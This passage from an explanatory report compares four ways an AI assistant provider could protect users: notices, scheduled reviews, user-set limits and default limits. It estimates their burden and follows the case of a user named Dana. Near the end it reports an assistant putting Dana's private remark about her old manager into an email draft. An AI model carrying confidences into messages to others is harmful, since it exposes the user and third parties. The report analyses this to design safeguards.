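A provider could notify users when a change happens, review the arrangement with them on a schedule, let them set limits in advance, or build limits into the product that apply without asking them. No trial has compared the four, so the last column is a judgement based on the evidence about each.

| Design | Burden on the user | Respect for choice | Likely protection |
|---|---|---|---|
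| Notice at the moment of change | Heavy if every flag triggers one; light if the product waits for a pattern | Informs her, but may give her nothing to decide | Weak against attachment; better for a new power, if she can refuse it |
| Scheduled review | Light: one or two short conversations a year | High, if she can skip it or change nothing | Moderate, but it may come months after the change |
| Limits the user sets in advance | Some effort at the start, little afterwards | High, if she can lift them | Good for what she foresaw, none for what she didn't |
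| Default limits | None | Depends on whether adults can change them | Strongest, but only for harms the provider can define |

With the 1,000 users in the detection example, a notice after every flag would mean about 755 notices a month. Waiting for a pattern would cut this to about 50, and reviewing every user's settings twice a year would take about 167 short conversations a month. Reviews need no detector, so the assistant doesn't have to guess who is upset, and nobody has to feel singled out. But the assistant would ask novelists and spreadsheet users the same questions as Dana, and many will answer without thinking.

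Limits set in advance suit people who know their own habits, and Yan's results favour a firm "never" over "ask me first". But in January Dana could not have set a sensible limit on confiding, because she did not know she would want to. A provider could offer her the choice again when the situation first arises, since by then she would know what she was deciding about.

Default limits have the opposite problem. They protect people who never read anything, but somebody else chooses the limits. For example, Shi and colleagues' limit on memory for emotional conversations would make Dana explain the layoff again every few nights, and Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that it would do little to reduce her attachment. A narrower default, which keeps private conversations out of messages to other people unless the user says otherwise, would barely inconvenience her.

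These designs can work together. Narrow defaults could rule out what hardly anyone would want, such as using confidences to sell things. The assistant would ask explicitly before taking on each new power, and a review once or twice a year would catch what the defaults and questions had missed. Notices about emotional conversations would be used least, perhaps only at sign-up and in an occasional passing mention of what the assistant can't do for someone.

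The email about Dana's old manager, which she approved without reading, shows why the order matters. The default would have kept her remark out of the draft from the start. A review in May might have stopped the email if she had thought to ask about cover letters. Neither a notice in March that her conversations had become emotional nor another approval button would have stopped it.
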